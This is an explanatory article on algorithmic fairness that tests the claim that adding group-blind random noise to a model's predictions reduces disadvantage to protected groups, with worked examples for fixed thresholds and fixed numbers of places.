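# Random noise in deployed predictions as a fairness measure: the argument and the evidence

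## Scores, decisions and differences between groups

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who receives a loan, an interview, a place or a benefit. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how such decisions affect different groups of people, and of what an organisation can do when the effects are unequal. Most remedies start from records of who belongs to which group. Some writers have proposed adding random noise to the predictions of a model in use, which does not require such records. Each person would receive a random draw from a range of outcomes, to reduce the influence of attributes such as race or sex. Whether that works depends on how a model arrives at a decision and on what counts as a difference between groups.

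### From features to a decision

A predictive model starts from features, which are recorded facts about a person such as income, exam marks and years in a job. A learning algorithm uses past cases with known outcomes to build a formula that converts features into a score. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) describes the most natural score as the probability of the outcome given the features. If a loan applicant scores 0.8, 80% of people with the same recorded features repay. Simpler scores are also common, such as the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A doctor who treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes is applying a cut-off to this score. The index tends to be too high for tall people, so some of the doctor's errors will be related to height.

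The organisation still has to turn each score into a yes or a no. With a fixed threshold, it selects everyone above that score, however many they are. Driving tests and much lending work this way. Barocas and colleagues show that a decision-maker who considers both kinds of error equally bad should say yes to scores above one half, and should raise the threshold if a wrong yes is worse than a wrong no. If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it forgoes by refusing a good customer, its break-even score is 4/(4+1), or 0.8.

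Under fixed capacity, the organisation has a set number of places and fills them from the top of the ranking, so the cutoff is the score of the last person accepted. Suppose four candidates with scores of 81, 74, 70 and 69 compete for three places. If the fourth candidate's score rises to 71, the third candidate loses their place even though their own score is still 70. Under a fixed threshold of 68, the same change would harm nobody, because all four candidates would be accepted before and after it.

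### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, for which it is illegal or unethical to disadvantage someone. The obvious precaution is to delete it from the data. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call the resulting standard fairness under unawareness in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods for incomplete data. Under this standard, a model counts as fair if it does not explicitly use the attribute.

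However, other features carry the same information. A permitted feature that does so is called a proxy, and the textbook example is a postcode in a city where people of different races live apart. Suppose that two groups are of equal size, that 90% of group A and 70% of group B repay their loans, and that 80% of A but only 20% of B live in the north of the city. A bank deletes the group column and keeps the district. Four in five northerners belong to A, so northerners repay at a rate of 86%, while southerners, who mostly belong to B, repay at 74%. With its cutoff at 0.8, the bank approves every northerner and no southerner, which means 80% of A and 20% of B. The gap is smaller than it would be if the bank knew only the group, because it would then approve all of A and none of B. But a 20-point difference in repayment has still become a 60-point difference in approvals, and the bank rejects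 creditworthy members of B in the south because of their neighbours' record.

Deleting the district as well would help in this toy city, but real records hold dozens of features. Many are weakly related to group membership but together reveal it quite well, and many are also useful for the prediction. A proxy doesn't always work against the disadvantaged group. For example, Texas guarantees a place at its state-funded universities to every student in the top tenth of a high school class. The rule doesn't mention race, and Barocas and colleagues point out that it promotes racial diversity only because the high schools are segregated.

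### Measuring the difference

Researchers have proposed many formal definitions of a fair decision rule. Barocas and colleagues reduce the definitions that compare groups to three mutually exclusive ones, and say that none of them is enough to show that a system is fair.

The simplest comparison is between selection rates, the share of each group that is selected. The selection-rate gap is one group's rate minus the other's, and the selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the US ban on discrimination at work, gave an example in *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979). An employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the gap is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 0.5.

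That ratio is well below the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the EEOC (2024) and other federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantial disadvantage to a race, sex or ethnic group. A smaller difference may still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. In 1979 the EEOC and its partner agencies called the rule a "rule of thumb" for directing their attention to serious discrepancies and said it was not a legal definition. Software packages that test models for bias now use the ratio as a metric. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace how this use spread and the confusion that follows when people apply the metric where the legal terms still apply.

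The rule's official status is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its hiring regulations. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC projected a final rescission of the interpretive guidelines for November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. These actions do not repeal Title VII, and the National Law Review stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still challenge a selection procedure that disadvantages a group. The employer must then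 prove that the procedure is job-related and a business necessity, so the four-fifths ratio remains a useful yardstick.

Unlike selection rates, the next two definitions take into account whether people are qualified. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people be selected at the same rate in every group. This rate is called the true positive rate. Equalised odds also requires every group to have the same false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people whom the rule selects. The following example has 100 applicants in each group.

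| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |

Both conditions hold. If the rule selected only 8 of the 80 unqualified people in B, the false positive rate there would drop to 10%, and the rule would still satisfy equal opportunity but not equalised odds. Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, measure this failure as the average of the differences in false positive rate and true positive rate, which is −5 percentage points here. Differences of opposite sign cancel in this average, so a group with a true positive rate 10 points higher and a false positive rate 10 points lower would score zero, the same score as when equalised odds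 holds.

"Qualified" here means whatever the organisation recorded as success. If managers have underrated women for years, a model can satisfy equal opportunity when measured against their ratings and still pass over women who are good at the job. Lenders also have the problem that they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Individual fairness makes no reference to groups and requires that people who are alike for the task get similar outcome probabilities. In the formal version, which Wang and colleagues set out, the distance between two people's outcome probabilities may be at most a constant L times the distance between the people themselves. Suppose the distance between two candidates is the difference in their test marks, and L is 0.02. Candidates with 70 and 71 marks may then differ by at most two percentage points in their chance of selection, so chances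 of 50% and 52% satisfy the condition. A pass mark of 71 violates it, because one candidate's chance is 0% and the other's is 100%. With this L, the chance of selection can rise from 0% to 100% only over a range of at least 50 marks. The condition's weakness is that somebody has to define the distance by deciding which differences between people matter, and Wang and colleagues note that this often takes expert knowledge of the domain.

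These conditions cannot in general all hold at once. Under equalised odds, the gap in selection rates between groups equals the difference in their shares of qualified people multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the table, this is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. A predictor that still distinguishes qualified people from unqualified ones can close the gap only by treating the groups differently at the same level of qualification, which breaks equalised odds and can also break individual fairness.

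### Where chance comes in

A pass mark is a deterministic rule, so the same features always lead to the same outcome. A randomised decision rule gives each person a probability of each outcome and then draws the outcome. If two candidates with identical records each have a 60% chance of success and their outcomes are drawn independently, exactly one of them will succeed in 48% of cases. Individual fairness compares their probabilities, so it counts them as treated alike. Whether the losing candidate should accept that is a moral question that this definition does not settle.

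Chance can also enter earlier, while engineers are building the model. They may shuffle the training cases, start the model from random values or add noise to the data. This randomness affects which model they end up with, but the finished model is normally a fixed formula, so a person who applies twice with the same features gets the same score twice. Prediction-time noise means random changes to the inputs, scores or rankings when the organisation uses the model on real cases, so the second application may have a different result. The noise is group-blind if its distribution is the same for everyone and the organisation sets it without knowing anyone's protected attribute. It is group-dependent if the attribute helps determine its size, direction or target. Ghosh and colleagues use "noisy" in a different sense, to describe attributes such as sex or race that are recorded with errors.

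### Why group data are often missing

Every measure above except individual fairness requires knowing who belongs to which group, and often nobody does. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious belief or political opinion. In the United States, according to Wang and colleagues, lenders have to treat credit applicants fairly without collecting or using their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Even where asking is lawful, people may decline to answer. Some job applicants who fear discrimination withhold their gender when the other sex dominates the field, and the same survey cites a figure of 14% for the proportion of teenage users who share complete profiles on Meta's platforms.

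Cost is another obstacle, especially for large datasets scraped from the web. An organisation can guess the missing attribute from names, addresses or photographs, but Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which errors in these guesses invalidated the guarantees of the fairness methods that used them.

US employers have been an exception because federal rules have required them to keep such records, but this may change. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the workforce reports known as EEO-1 to EEO-6. In the EEO-1, private employers with 100 or more staff report each year how many employees they have by job category, sex, race and national origin. The report covers only current employees, so abolishing it would not by itself remove data on applicants. The agenda described by the National Law Review includes a separate plan to drop the guidelines' record-keeping requirements,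 which is more directly relevant to selection.

A fairness method that needs no group data is attractive because a bank or employer could use it without breaking a privacy rule, asking an unwelcome question or paying for a survey. But to find out whether the method narrowed a gap between groups, someone must still learn the group membership of at least a sample of the people concerned.

### Two groups half a standard deviation apart

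Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. The scores overlap heavily, and a randomly chosen member of B outscores a randomly chosen member of A 36% of the time. Even so, applying the same cutoff score to everyone produces large differences in selection between the groups.

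| Who is selected | Group A | Group B | Selection-rate gap | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points | 0.82 |
| Everyone above 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% | 19.1 points | 0.62 |
| Everyone above 1 | 15.9% | 6.7% | 9.2 points | 0.42 |
| The best 400 of the 2,000 | 26.8% | 13.2% | 13.6 points | 0.49 |

The first three rows use fixed thresholds, and the last uses a fixed capacity, which puts the threshold at about 0.62. As the threshold rises, the ratio keeps falling, but the gap widens to a peak of 19.7 points when the threshold is midway between the two means, and then shrinks. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 halves the gap but makes the ratio worse, so a claim that some change "reduces the difference between the groups" can be true on one measure and false on the other. Only the most lenient rule in the table passes the four-fifths test.

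The example leaves open why the means differ. Members of B may on average be less likely to repay or to do the job well, perhaps because of earlier disadvantage, or the score may understate what they can do. The reason doesn't affect the selection rates, but it does affect the true and false positive rates.

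## The claim that noise helps protected groups

Nicholas Teague's *Stochastic Perturbations of Tabular Features for Non-Deterministic Inference with Automunge* (2022) contains the idea that prediction-time noise might help protected groups. The paper describes how Automunge, an open-source Python library for data preparation that Teague develops, can add random noise to a table of data before a model makes predictions from it. The library also fills in missing entries, rescales numbers and converts categories into codes that a learning algorithm can use. Teague gave a short talk on the paper at a workshop of the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning.

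Engineers have long added noise to training data because it can stop a model from fitting accidental details of the sample. Teague proposed adding it to new cases as well, or only to new cases. The possible uses Teague lists include protection against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Fairness is another, though Teague writes only that random predictions "may have relevance to fairness considerations".

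### How the library adds noise

Automunge adds noise to a table one entry at a time, using two random draws for each entry. The first determines whether the entry receives noise, and the second determines what that noise is.

For a number, the library first subtracts the feature's average and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a standardised value z. It then computes

z′ = z + b × e

where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and e is a random number from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. At prediction time the defaults are p = 0.03 and σ = 0.03. Suppose that applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of $15,000. Someone who earns $46,000 then has a 97% chance that the model sees exactly $46,000. In the other 3% of cases the figure moves, and about two times in three it moves by less than $450.

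Automunge's "pass-through" transforms add noise to an existing data pipeline without otherwise changing the table. The documentation gives two different defaults for σ, both small. Teague's text gives 0.03 standard deviations at prediction time, but a code sample shortly afterwards sets 0.06 and labels it as the default.

The user can replace the Gaussian distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails. If the two have the same standard deviation, a Laplace draw lands more than three standard deviations from zero 1.4% of the time and a Gaussian draw 0.27% of the time. The user can also choose noise that is always positive or always negative. The random numbers can come from a quantum computer, which the paper discusses at length. This has little bearing on fairness, since an ordinary random number generator produces practically the same selection rates.

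At prediction time, each categorical entry has a 0.01 chance of being changed. The library replaces a selected entry with a randomly drawn category, by default weighting the draw by how common each category was in the training data. If 60% of past applicants owned their home and 10% lived with relatives, "owner" is drawn six times as often as "with relatives". A variant called swap noise copies the entry from another row of the table. Teague notes that this may not suit a model that receives one case at a time, as a lender's often does. The paper's example of swap noise uses column names from the *Titanic* passenger list and includes sex among the columns that receive noise, so a protected attribute can receive noise if the table contains it.

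These settings leave most records unchanged. With ten numerical features and five categories, the chance that the first draw picks none of them is 0.97¹⁰ × 0.99⁵, or 70%. An organisation also has to turn the noise on for new cases, because the library's original configuration adds noise only to the training data.

### The argument in five steps

The paper does not lay out its case for fairness as a formal argument. It can be rebuilt like this:

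1. Noise turns a single result into a distribution of results centred on the model's output.
2. Members of protected groups therefore meet a broader range of results.
3. A broader range of results reduces the effect of the protected attribute on outcomes.
4. None of this requires anyone to know the attribute.
5. So predictions with noise are fairer than predictions without it.

Teague states outright that noise makes the result random, which is the main subject of the paper. Teague also brings up the broader range in the experiments, where thicker-tailed noise may expose predictions in general to a wider range of scenarios. The method works without the protected attribute because the software's noise settings refer to no protected feature unless the user names one. The argument's conclusion is stronger than Teague's "may have relevance". The argument also depends on step 3, but neither the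 formulas nor the experiments give a reason for it, so the reader has to supply one.

The Gaussian noise is centred on the recorded value, but its effect on decisions can still be one-sided. If a lender approves everyone above an income cutoff and uses no other feature, an applicant 0.01 standard deviations above the cutoff is certain of approval without noise. With the default noise, the applicant's income changes in 3% of cases and falls below the cutoff in 37% of those, giving a 1.1% chance of refusal. Noise can only hurt this applicant, while someone just below the cutoff can only benefit. In an appendix on causal inference, Teague similarly expects the noise in the model's output to be non-symmetric and "of exotic nature".

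In the same example, noise broadens the range of decisions only for applicants very near the cutoff, whichever group they belong to. For an applicant 0.1 standard deviations below the cutoff, the chance that noise turns a refusal into an approval is about 1 in 78,000, so the score varies a little but the decision practically never changes.

One of the library's other encodings does pull people slightly towards the middle, as a side effect of keeping values in range. It rescales a feature to run from 0 to 1 and shrinks any noise that points towards the nearer end. For someone at 0.1, noise of +0.02 is added in full, while noise of −0.02 shrinks to −0.004. Low values therefore drift upwards on average, and high values drift downwards. The library corrects the average drift across the whole feature but not each person's. If the feature is spread symmetrically around 0.5, the default settings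 shrink the gap between any two people's expected values by only about 0.05%.

Step 3 is also ambiguous. If chance adds to the variation in outcomes, the protected attribute explains a smaller share of that variation even when the average difference between the groups stays the same. Someone worried about discrimination would normally want the difference itself to shrink.

### "Fairness" in automated planning

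To support the link to fairness, Teague cites Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021), *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*. The paper is about automated planning, the branch of computer science that looks for rules of action to take a machine from a starting state to a goal. FOND stands for "fully observable non-deterministic", which means that the machine can always detect its current state, but an action can have more than one outcome.

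Suppose a robot has to pick up a block and its gripper sometimes slips. The obvious rule is to keep trying until the grip holds. This solves the problem if every possible outcome must eventually occur, in which case planners call the action "fair". They call it "adversarial" if the gripper might slip every time, and then the rule does not solve the problem.

Rodriguez and colleagues define a path through the states as fair if every state that occurs infinitely often is followed infinitely often by each of its possible successors. They prove that a rule is a solution that always keeps the goal reachable if and only if all its fair paths lead to the goal. Their own contribution is to let the user make fairness assumptions about particular actions and attach conditions to them. For example, an action may have to produce all of its outcomes in the long run only if certain other actions eventually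 stop. They also describe a program that finds solutions under these assumptions and compare its speed with that of other planners.

This definition doesn't mention people, groups or protected attributes. To apply it to lending, we could treat the bank's decision as the action, with approval and refusal as its outcomes. But the condition restricts only states that recur forever, so it would not constrain the bank unless the applicant applied endlessly with the same record. Any single loan decision meets the condition automatically, including a refusal by a bank that turns down every member of one race.

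The argument would also fail if people could reapply forever. Suppose members of group A have a 50% chance of approval each time they apply, and members of group B have a 0.1% chance. If the draws are independent, both groups will get both outcomes infinitely often, so the process is fair in the planner's sense. But a member of A needs two applications on average to get an approval, while a member of B needs a thousand. The applicant who was 0.1 standard deviations short of the cutoff would need about 78,000 applications on average.

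The closest real case is probably a job seeker who applies to many employers that use the same model but each add their own noise. Someone with a 1% chance at each of 100 employers has a 63% chance of at least one success, whereas a fixed rule would reject them every time. This is a reasonable argument for randomness, but it depends on chances much larger than the default noise gives most people. It also does not show that the two groups' chances become more alike.

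### What the benchmarks measured

Teague's experiments used one data set, the IEEE-CIS collection of payment records, on which models learn to detect fraud. Teague chose it for its size and familiarity, and gives limited computing resources as a reason for not using more. The experiments took about two months on a dedicated workstation. They compared noise in the training data, in the test data (which stands in for new cases) and in both. They also varied the amount and type of noise, and tested numerical and categorical features separately and together.

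The results depended on the kind of model. Neural networks predicted better after training on numbers with Gaussian noise, and this training also made them robust to similar noise in new cases. Networks trained without noise did worse when new cases contained it. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees, did worse when the training data contained noise but lost little when mild noise was added only at prediction time. CatBoost, another tree-based program, lost some performance at the smallest level of numerical noise and not much more as the level rose. Noise in categories hurt the neural networks and CatBoost more than numerical noise did, with performance falling roughly in a straight line as the share of changed entries rose. Gaussian and Laplace noise gave almost the same results in the neural networks.

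Teague concluded that the default settings were conservative, and that an organisation could add noise to an existing XGBoost system with a manageable loss of performance. This is useful because many organisations use this type of program to make predictions from tables. But the experiments measured only predictive performance and did not compare selection rates or error rates between groups, so they cannot show whether noise reduced the influence of anyone's protected attribute.

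The good performance results make the fairness claim harder to support. The simplest explanation for noise that barely lowers performance is that it changes very few predictions, in which case it can't change the difference between groups by much either. Many predictions could change while the performance score stays level if as many errors disappear as arise, but that seems unlikely when 3% of numerical entries move by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Larger noise would change more decisions, but the performance results for mild noise would no longer apply.

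The library would make it fairly simple to test the claim directly. Teague points out that a user can pass the same cases through it with and without noise, keeping the fixed prediction as a reference. An organisation that knew the group membership of a sample could run its model on both versions many times and compare the average gaps in selection rates between groups.

### A warning, and a correction that needs the attribute

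Teague's appendix section on protected attributes is about the risk that noise affects some groups more than others. Teague cites Khani and Liang (2019), *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. Loss discrepancy is a difference between groups in a model's average error. The same amount of noise can be small relative to a feature's spread in one group and large relative to its spread in another.

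Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 among all applicants, 1.2 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 is 2.5% of the spread within A and 5% of the spread within B. It blurs the differences among members of B twice as much, so the model may be worse at telling good risks from bad ones in that group.

Teague's correction multiplies the noise for each group by σₛ/σₐ, where σₛ is the feature's standard deviation in that group and σₐ is its standard deviation overall. In the example, members of A receive noise of 0.036 and members of B receive 0.018, which is 3% of each group's spread. For categories, the library calculates the replacement frequencies separately within each group. The user turns on the correction by naming the column that holds the protected attribute, and each feature that receives noise can have only one such column.

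The correction makes the noise depend on the group, so the user must have the protected attribute for the training data and for each new applicant, which contradicts step 4 of the argument. An organisation without those records can use only the uncorrected version, to which the warning applies. The correction also only equalises the relative amount of noise each group receives. It does not address a disadvantage already in the model's predictions.

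Teague calls the correction "an as yet untested hypothesis with a clean implementation". In the library's release notes, which the software-security company Safety reproduces, the entry for the new option gives the reasoning but describes the practice only as "expected to benefit loss discrepancy". The entry for the next release lists a bug fix to how the option worked for one type of categorical noise. Neither entry reports a trial of the option's effect on any group.

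### Later work

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether Automunge's noise changes outcomes for protected groups. Teague's later paper, *Feature Encodings for Gradient Boosting with Automunge* (September 2022), used a much broader benchmark of 31 data sets to compare ways of encoding numbers and categories for XGBoost. It measured tuning time and classification performance. The paper mentions prediction-time noise in one sentence, as a feature that the library offers.

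Other researchers have since combined noise with fairness methods, but for different purposes. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs to meet a chosen group criterion. The method also makes small random changes to the scores, because exact equality between groups generally requires some randomness, for instance to separate people whose scores are tied. The paper states that this perturbation "does not affect fairness" and increases prediction error in proportion to its size, so it recommends making the perturbation as small as the computer's precision allows. The adjustment, rather than the noise, equalises the groups. This result applies to that method and does not prove that noise on its own has no effect, but it does not support the idea that more noise means more fairness.

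*FairNVT* (2026) comes closer to supporting the claim. In this method, a neural network learns one internal representation of the information needed for the task and another of the sensitive attribute. The method adds Gaussian noise to the second and then combines the two. On three data sets of images and text, it reduced differences between groups in selection rates and error rates while keeping task performance high. However, it adds noise to the representation of the attribute, whereas Automunge adds it to all the chosen features. The method also includes training terms that directly reward fairness and keep the two representations apart, so the improvement can't be attributed to noise alone.

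An appendix to *FairNVT* contains a result that might supply part of the missing reason for step 3. The selection-rate gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any one event. For the earlier example of two groups half a standard deviation apart, this distance equals the peak gap of 19.7 points. Adding random noise from the same distribution to everyone's score can never increase this distance, and Gaussian noise reduces it. Noise therefore lowers the upper limit on the gap, but most cutoffs produce a gap below that limit, and at some of them noise makes the gap larger.

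## What noise does to the gap between groups

The effect of noise is easiest to work out when an organisation leaves its model unchanged and adds a random number to each score. Suppose these numbers average zero and have a standard deviation of s, measured in units of the spread of scores within a group. Everyone's number comes from the same distribution and is independent of their score, their group and everyone else's number. We can apply this group-blind noise to the earlier example of two groups half a standard deviation apart.

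### The attenuation formula

Adding numbers that average zero leaves both means where they were, so group A still averages 0 and group B still averages −0.5. The spread does change. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, rises from 1 to 1 + s² within each group, because the variances of unrelated quantities add up. The standardised difference d is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation within groups, so with noise it becomes

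d′ = d / √(1 + s²)

With s = 1, the standardised difference falls from 0.5 to 0.5/1.414, or 0.35.

Psychologists call this effect attenuation and usually treat it as a problem. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) derives the formula for tests that contain measurement error, to correct the belief that unreliable tests undermine comparisons between individuals but not between groups. The formula uses reliability, the proportion of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. Here the reliability is 1/(1 + s²), and the standardised difference is multiplied by the square root of the reliability.

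Noise also makes the score less useful. Suppose that within each group the score has a correlation of r with the outcome the organisation cares about, such as later job performance. The noise has nothing to do with performance, so it adds to the spread of the scores without adding to what they share with the outcome. The correlation becomes

r′ = r / √(1 + s²)

Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, presents the two formulas together. Both have the same divisor, so this kind of noise reduces the standardised difference and the correlation by the same percentage. The table assumes a correlation of 0.4 before the noise is added.

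| Noise (s) | Standardised difference | Correlation with outcome | Chance that a random member of B outscores a random member of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 46% |

The difference between groups shrinks more slowly than people tend to expect. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, describe an employer who has a test with a standardised difference of 1.0 and adds a second, unrelated test on which the groups do not differ. Many of their colleagues guess that the combined difference will be 0.5, but it is 0.71. Adding a third, fourth and fifth test of the same kind reduces it only to 0.58, 0.50 and 0.45. The arithmetic is the same for noise, with one extra test equivalent to s = 1. However, a real second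 test may also predict job performance, which can make up for the predictive power lost by diluting the first test. Noise cannot do this because it predicts nothing.

This makes noise a good baseline for judging other methods. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, use it to judge confidence scores for image classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. Their groups are types of picture, such as water birds photographed on land. They call a confidence score "noise-dominated" if mixing random numbers into a standard score would do at least as well on both the gap between groups and the error rate, and better on one of them. One alternative, the model's raw score for its top answer, was not noise-dominated for any of the three models on the bird pictures, but it was for one of the three on a second set of pictures. They also prove that the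 gap disappears at every cutoff only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. In our example, only a pure lottery achieves this, because the means stay half a unit apart with any finite amount of noise.

### Noise of the default size

Automunge's default noise at prediction time has a standard deviation of 0.03. If we treat the score as a single standardised feature and add this noise to every entry, the standardised difference between groups is divided by √1.0009, or 1.00045. A difference of 0.5 narrows by 0.045%, to 0.4998.

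If the organisation accepts everyone who scores above 0, the noise would get about one more member of B accepted for every 12,600 who apply. But by default the library changes only 3% of numerical entries, so the true figure is nearer one in 420,000. The figure stays the same if the score adds up ten unrelated features with equal weights, because the spread of the total and the noise in it grow by the same factor. A model whose output jumps at certain input values could respond more strongly to the noise near those values.

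Narrowing the standardised difference by even 10% would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.48, 16 times the default, on every score. That much noise would also reduce the correlation by 10%.

### Fixed thresholds

The standardised difference is a property of the scores, but applicants care about who gets selected. With normally distributed scores and a fixed threshold t, the share of a group with mean μ that scores above the threshold is

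selection rate = 1 − Φ((t − μ) / √(1 + s²))

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) derives a formula of this form. Noise has the same effect on a group's selection rate as moving the threshold closer to that group's mean. It therefore pulls every selection rate towards 50%, raising rates below one half and lowering rates above it.

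A strict threshold of 2 is 2 standard deviations above the mean of A and 2.5 above the mean of B, so the rule selects 2.3% of A and 0.6% of B. Noise with s = 1 divides these distances by 1.414, to 1.41 and 1.77, and the selection rates rise to 7.9% and 3.9%. The gap more than doubles, from 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points, but the ratio of B's rate to A's improves from 0.27 to 0.49. The table gives the same calculation for other thresholds, with gaps and ratios calculated from unrounded rates.

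| Who is selected | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone above −2 | 97.7% → 92.1% | 93.3% → 85.6% | 4.4 → 6.6 | 0.95 → 0.93 |
| Everyone above −1 | 84.1% → 76.0% | 69.1% → 63.8% | 15.0 → 12.2 | 0.82 → 0.84 |
| Everyone above 0 | 50.0% → 50.0% | 30.9% → 36.2% | 19.1 → 13.8 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| Everyone above 1 | 15.9% → 24.0% | 6.7% → 14.4% | 9.2 → 9.5 | 0.42 → 0.60 |
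| Everyone above 2 | 2.3% → 7.9% | 0.6% → 3.9% | 1.7 → 4.0 | 0.27 → 0.49 |

Noise clearly narrows the gap when the threshold is near the middle of the scores. When the threshold is very high, noise improves the ratio between the groups' pass rates but widens the gap. When it is very low, noise makes both measures worse. For example, adding noise to a driving test that nearly everyone passes would fail more people from both groups, with a larger increase in group B.

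At the threshold of 2, noise also quadruples the number of people selected, from 29 to 117 of the 2,000. Most of the people added had original scores well below 2. Among the selected members of A, fewer than one in five would have passed without noise, and the average original score falls from 2.37 to 1.32.

However, an organisation that judges noise only by the average quality of the people it selects can mistake a loss for an improvement. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) measures the loss from noise by adding up the wrong decisions, each weighted by how far the person was from the threshold. With a fixed threshold, this loss never falls as noise grows. But if the noise-free rule accepts more than about 80% of people, and quality and noise are normally distributed and unrelated, a little noise raises the average quality of those accepted, because it mostly removes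 people who were only just above the threshold.

### Who gains and who loses

With a fixed threshold, a person's chance of selection depends on how far their original score is from the threshold. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, someone 0.1 below the threshold goes from no chance to 34%, and someone 0.1 above it goes from certainty to 66%. The chance is 2% for someone 0.5 below the threshold and about 1 in 32,000 for someone 1 below it. More noise affects people further from the threshold.

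Adding noise makes the rule fairer in one sense. With noise of s = 1, the chance of selection never changes by more than 40 percentage points per standard deviation of score, so two people 0.1 apart have chances that differ by at most 4 points. Individual fairness requires a limit like this, and noise provides one without any group data, while a fixed threshold cannot meet it.

Two people with the same score have the same chance of selection, whichever group they belong to. So noise can change the gap only because the groups have different numbers of people near the threshold. At a threshold of 0, group A has 191 members within half a standard deviation below it and 191 within the same distance above it. The gains and losses cancel, and A's selection rate stays at 50%. Group B has 191 members within the same distance below the threshold and 150 above it, so more of its members can gain than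 lose.

At a threshold of 2, A has 44 members just below it and 17 just above, while B has 17 just below and 5 just above. In both groups, noise could lift more members over the threshold than it could drop below it, but most of those it could lift are in A because few members of B score near the threshold. With s = 1, A gains 56 selections and B gains 32, so the gap widens.

Adding a small amount of noise raises a group's selection rate most when the threshold is one standard deviation above the group's mean. As a result, noise narrows the gap when the threshold is within about one standard deviation of the midpoint between the two means, and widens it when the threshold is further away. With s = 1, the turning point is about 1.2 standard deviations from the midpoint. Thresholds for jobs and university places with many applicants per opening are often well past that point, but the number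 of openings is usually fixed, which changes the calculation.

### When places are limited

Under fixed capacity, noise can't increase the number of people selected, so if it lifts more people over the old cutoff, the cutoff has to rise. Suppose the organisation in the strict example has 29 places, the number it filled without noise. With s = 1, the cutoff rises from 2 to about 2.9. The selection rates become 2.1% for A and 0.8% for B, so the gap shrinks from 1.7 to 1.2 points and the ratio rises from 0.27 to 0.40. Rounded to whole people, A gets 21 places instead of 23, and B gets 8 instead of 6.

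The same noise on the same scores more than doubles the gap between groups under a fixed threshold, but cuts it by about a quarter when the number of places is fixed. The most favourable setting for using noise as a fairness measure is a fixed number of places and two groups whose scores are normally distributed with equal spreads. In that setting, noise always improves both the gap and the ratio.

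In the earlier case of 400 places for 2,000 people, noise with s = 1 lowers A's selection rate from 26.8% to 24.9% and raises B's from 13.2% to 15.1%. The gap shrinks by 28%, from 13.6 to 9.8 points, but the average original score of the people selected drops from 1.19 to 0.79. A pure lottery would give an average of −0.25, so selection by score also loses 28% of its advantage over a lottery.

| | Group A | Group B |
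|---|---|---|
| Selected without noise | 268 | 132 |
| Lose their place | 110 | 59 |
| Gain a place | 91 | 78 |
| Selected with noise | 249 | 151 |

On average, 169 of the 400 places go to different people, for a net transfer of 19 places from A to B. In the process, 59 members of B lose places they had earned on score, and 91 members of A gain places they had not earned. An organisation that knew everyone's group could transfer 19 places by changing 19 decisions in each group. Group-blind noise has to change many more decisions because it can't select people by group.

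Lu and Smits prove that when the selection rate is fixed, more noise can never raise the share of selected people who exceed a given quality standard, whatever that standard is and however the scores are distributed. Noise improves the chances of people who score below a certain value and reduces the chances of those who score above it. In *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems*, Khalili, Zhang and colleagues (2020) find a similar loss for a different random procedure with limited places, in which accuracy falls steadily as randomness rises.

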